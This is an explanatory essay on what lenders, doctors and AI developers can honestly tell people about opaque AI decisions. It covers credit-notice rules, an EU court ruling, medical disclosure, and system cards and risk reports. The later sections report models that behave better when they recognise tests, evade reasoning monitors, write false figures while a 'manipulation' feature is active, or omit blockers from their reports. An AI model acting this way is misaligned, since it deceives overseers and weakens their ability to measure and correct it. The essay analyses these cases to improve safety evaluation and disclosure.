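The bureau changed Regulation B in April 2026. The law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings describes three main changes, none of which concerns the reasons in refusal notices. They took effect on July 21, 2026, according to NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries*. But one change could make truthful reasons more important. The bureau now says that the Act doesn't make lenders liable for disparate impact, meaning a policy that treats everyone alike on paper but harms one group more. An applicant who can't rely on disparate impact may have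 to show that the lender treated her differently because of her race, for example, and a false reason would help the lender conceal that.

Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, writes that the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" on complex algorithms on May 5, 2026, which suggests that it has already brought the guidance back. But the number, month and content closely resemble those of the withdrawn circular from May 2022, so Liput may have confused the two.

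Another federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. In November 2026 it published a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI, announced in OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). (The OCC now calls AI "super intelligence.") According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework states that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, but that opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a violation. The framework creates no enforceable standards.

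Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the OCC's AI guidance for banks doesn't deal with models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every refusal made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Applicants already have a right to specific reasons, so the audits would add more than the guarantee. An applicant can't tell whether the reasons in her refusal letter are the real ones, but an auditor who can run the model could check.

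From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose that they use AI, show people all the data it used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026). A bank can hand over the data without understanding its model, and borrowers can check the data themselves. A borrower who finds someone else's unpaid bill in her file can get it removed, even if nobody can tell her how much it affected the refusal.

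### What Europe counts as an explanation

SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes the leading European case, in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that the customer, known in court as CK, hadn't received it, and the question of what such information must include went to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

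The Court ruled in February 2025 (case C-203/22) that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because she probably couldn't understand either. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

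This suggestion helps a bank that uses a black-box model. "How the data were used" could mean the steps inside the network, which perhaps nobody at the bank can describe. It could also mean the data's effect on the result, which the bank can find out by running the model again with different data. The Court's example fits the second meaning. But because of the word "actually", the bank cannot present a simpler model as the real one, even if the two usually give the same answers.

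The Court also ruled that a company claiming its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This would help if the company wanted to hide a readable formula, but a judge who received a model's billion parameters would understand them no better than the company's engineers do.

SmarterArticles reports that some researchers doubt how much the ruling achieves. A legal scholar in Poland calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and three researchers in Germany argue that the most popular explanation methods can't show a person whether the decision about her was wrong. The second point is correct, since an accurate account of how a model used CK's income would not settle whether refusing her was right. But the account could show her that the model had used the wrong income,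 which would give her grounds to complain.

The EU's AI Act adds two duties for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for a bank to interpret its output and use it properly, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Article 86 entitles the person affected to ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right also applies when a bank employee made the decision with the help of a score, whereas the privacy law's right to an explanation is aimed at automated decisions like the one about CK.

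Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, complain that the Act uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. They worked from the 2021 draft, but the final Article 13 still requires "sufficiently transparent" operation without defining how much is sufficient. A bank could reasonably argue that it had met Article 86 by telling a borrower that the score decided the outcome and that her debts and short credit history lowered it. Neither article plainly requires an account of the network's internal computation.

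The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing Article 13 for uses such as credit scoring until December 2, 2027 at the latest. It didn't propose postponing Article 86, so a bank's two duties may start on different dates.

A company may also lack the information it needs to comply. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a bank on the requirements for software that ranks job applicants. Such software often relies on a language model from another company. The firm that builds the recruitment system must meet the Act's requirements, but it may depend on the model's developer for the technical evidence. If the developer keeps that evidence secret, the employer can't oversee the system properly, and rejected applicants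 get a poorer explanation.

### What a doctor can tell a patient

Orgad and colleagues write that a radiologist needs to know whether the software's diagnosis depends on medically relevant features of the scan, rather than which pixels affected it. Most doctors who use an opaque model don't know this, so they can't tell their patients.

In June 2024 the American, Canadian and British medical-device regulators published guiding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. They want developers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, which they define as information about how the device reached its result. Because the logic is expected only when available, a device can meet the principles even if nobody can supply this information.

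A doctor may still have strong evidence that the software helps. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI that selected which scans needed a second radiologist and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists with AI found more cancers during screening. In results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, about 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial showed that the AI group did not do appreciably worse. A doctor in a similar screening programme can tell a patient this without knowing how the network recognises a tumour.

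Honest disclosure becomes harder when the patient asks about her own scan. Suppose the software marks an area and the doctor sees an irregular lump there. The doctor can truthfully say, "There's an irregular lump here, and we should do a biopsy," and the lump is a good reason for the biopsy. But that is the doctor's reason, and the software may have reacted to something else, so the doctor shouldn't tell her that the software flagged the area because of the lump's irregular edge.

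Now suppose the doctor looks at the marked area and sees nothing wrong. An honest answer might be:

> The software marked this area. I can't see anything unusual there, and I don't know why the software marked it. Last year our hospital did biopsies on 200 patients in this situation, and six had cancer. We can do a biopsy now or take another scan in three months.

The patient now knows that about 3% of people in her position had cancer, which helps her choose. The hospital can give this figure only if it kept records of what happened when the software and the doctor disagreed. If it didn't, the doctor has to admit that too. The overall accuracy figure in the manufacturer's brochure is a poor substitute, because it includes all the easy cases in which the software and doctors agreed.

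Surveys suggest that patients want to know when AI is involved. Platt and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 American adults for *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2024), and more than 60% strongly agreed that being notified was important to them. Ploug and colleagues (2021) asked about 1,000 Danes to choose between hypothetical hospitals that used AI in different ways. Whether a doctor remained responsible for the decision influenced their choices most, and whether the AI's decisions were explainable came second. A doctor can always tell a patient who is responsible, even when the AI's decision can't be explained. People in such surveys don't have to give anything up for an explanation, so the results don't show how many would accept a less accurate diagnosis to get one.

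Some American states now require doctors to disclose their use of AI, but doctors can comply with the laws in Texas and California without explaining the model. In Texas, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must tell their patients. In California, clinics that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's health must say so in the message and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message.

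Telling a patient only that AI was involved gives her little to decide. To consent, she also needs to know the alternatives, such as having a second radiologist read the scan. If the hospital uses AI on every scan, it should tell her so, because otherwise she may think she can refuse it.

### What AI companies report, and on what evidence

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they argue for an overall conclusion, such as that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A bank has to explain one decision about one person, but a developer writing a risk report makes a claim about how a model will behave with millions of users, including in situations that haven't arisen yet.

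Developers rely on three main kinds of evidence, each with its own gaps:

| Evidence | What developers look at | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | What the model does in situations they set up | Situations nobody thought of, and a model that behaves better because it recognises the test |
| Monitoring | What the model does and writes in real use | Actions the monitor doesn't cover, and reasons the model never writes down |
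| Internal inspection | Activations inside the network | Anything the tools can't detect or describe |

Most of what OpenAI reported in November 2026 about the alignment of its newest models came from behavioural tests. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This disclosure is useful because a customer can act on it, for instance by checking that the model opened every file it was supposed to.

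Anthropic also used interpretability tools for its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers had noticed that the model often said it seemed to be in a test. They looked for internal representations connected with recognising a test and suppressed them during test scenarios. In some cases the model then behaved worse, so its good behaviour had apparently depended partly on recognising the tests. The researchers couldn't have established this from its answers alone. Suppressing the representations may have disturbed other things too, so the result doesn't show how often the model would misbehave in real use.

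In Anthropic's later audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a tool again gave the developer evidence about what lay behind an action, showing that "manipulation" was active inside the model as it wrote false figures. Orgad and colleagues count Anthropic's analysis of activations during a 2025 safety audit among the uses of interpretability that had evidence behind them and led to concrete action. They also note that most of these methods need direct access to a model's weights, which companies usually keep secret for their strongest models. Outsiders who read a system card therefore usually can't repeat its internal inspections, though they can repeat some of the behavioural tests.

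### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined one of these reports with access to non-public material. In the report, Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low for its models. METR published its assessment on October 20, 2026, as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

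METR's best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher.

These judgements are compatible, because a conclusion can be true even if the evidence offered for it is weak. METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training methods. The argument that a model is safe because it couldn't carry out a catastrophic plan gets weaker each time the company releases a more capable one, while evidence that a model wouldn't try to might still count for something after an upgrade.

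An honest summary would therefore include the reason as well as the conclusion. If a company writes, "We think the risk is low because this model probably isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe," a regulator will know to look again when the next model arrives. Without the reason, readers can't tell whether the company has solved the underlying problem, and many will assume that it has.

METR also found that examples left out of the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. A company can have good reasons to withhold details, since describing how a model got past a monitor might help someone else do the same. But if the withheld cases are less favourable than the published ones, readers of the public version will overestimate the monitoring. The company could avoid this by stating that it left out some failures and that they lowered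 its own confidence in the monitoring.

### When a model knows it is being tested

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model detected when it was being tested, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

If a model can detect when it is being tested, the misbehaviour rate its developer reports can be far too low. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it doesn't detect a test, and never when it does. If it detects 90% of tests, it will miss 100 out of 1,000 and misbehave in about five of those. The developer will measure a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in real use. If the next version detects 98% of tests, it will miss only 20 and misbehave in about one, so the measured rate will fall to 0.1%. The new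 model will look five times safer although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

The signs OpenAI reported don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves like this, since a model can recognise a test and act no differently. But a company that published good test results without mentioning such signs would leave out information its readers need, so OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting them.

Monitoring could make up for weak tests, since it covers real use. But if a model also gets better at evading monitors, both kinds of evidence become weaker. A developer can compare how the model behaves in tests it seems to recognise and in tests it doesn't, but this helps only as far as the developer can tell them apart. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders suggest that Claude sometimes recognises a test without saying so, so developers may need to inspect a model's internals just to find out how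 reliable the behavioural tests are.

### What California and New York require companies to publish

California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

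From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation.

Neither law requires a company to explain how its model works inside. A developer could comply by publishing its procedures and summarising its tests, without using an interpretability tool. Demanding more would be hard at present, because nobody can fully explain a leading model. A law that required a full explanation would either keep these models off the market or encourage companies to publish explanations they could not support.

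Lawmakers could ask companies to disclose what they do know. A developer that inspected its model's activations could report what it looked for and how often the same method finds flaws that researchers have planted. If publishing the details would be risky, the developer could show them to a regulator or an outside reviewer, as happened with METR. Cofone and Strandburg argue for rules like this, which give different audiences different information, so that a company can't use the risks of public disclosure to justify withholding information from everyone.

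California's law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This provision is the closest to a general duty of honesty. If a developer assured the public that its model could never deceive anyone, based on tests the model may have detected, it would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable. Publishing the test results along with the evidence that the model detected the tests would be much safer.
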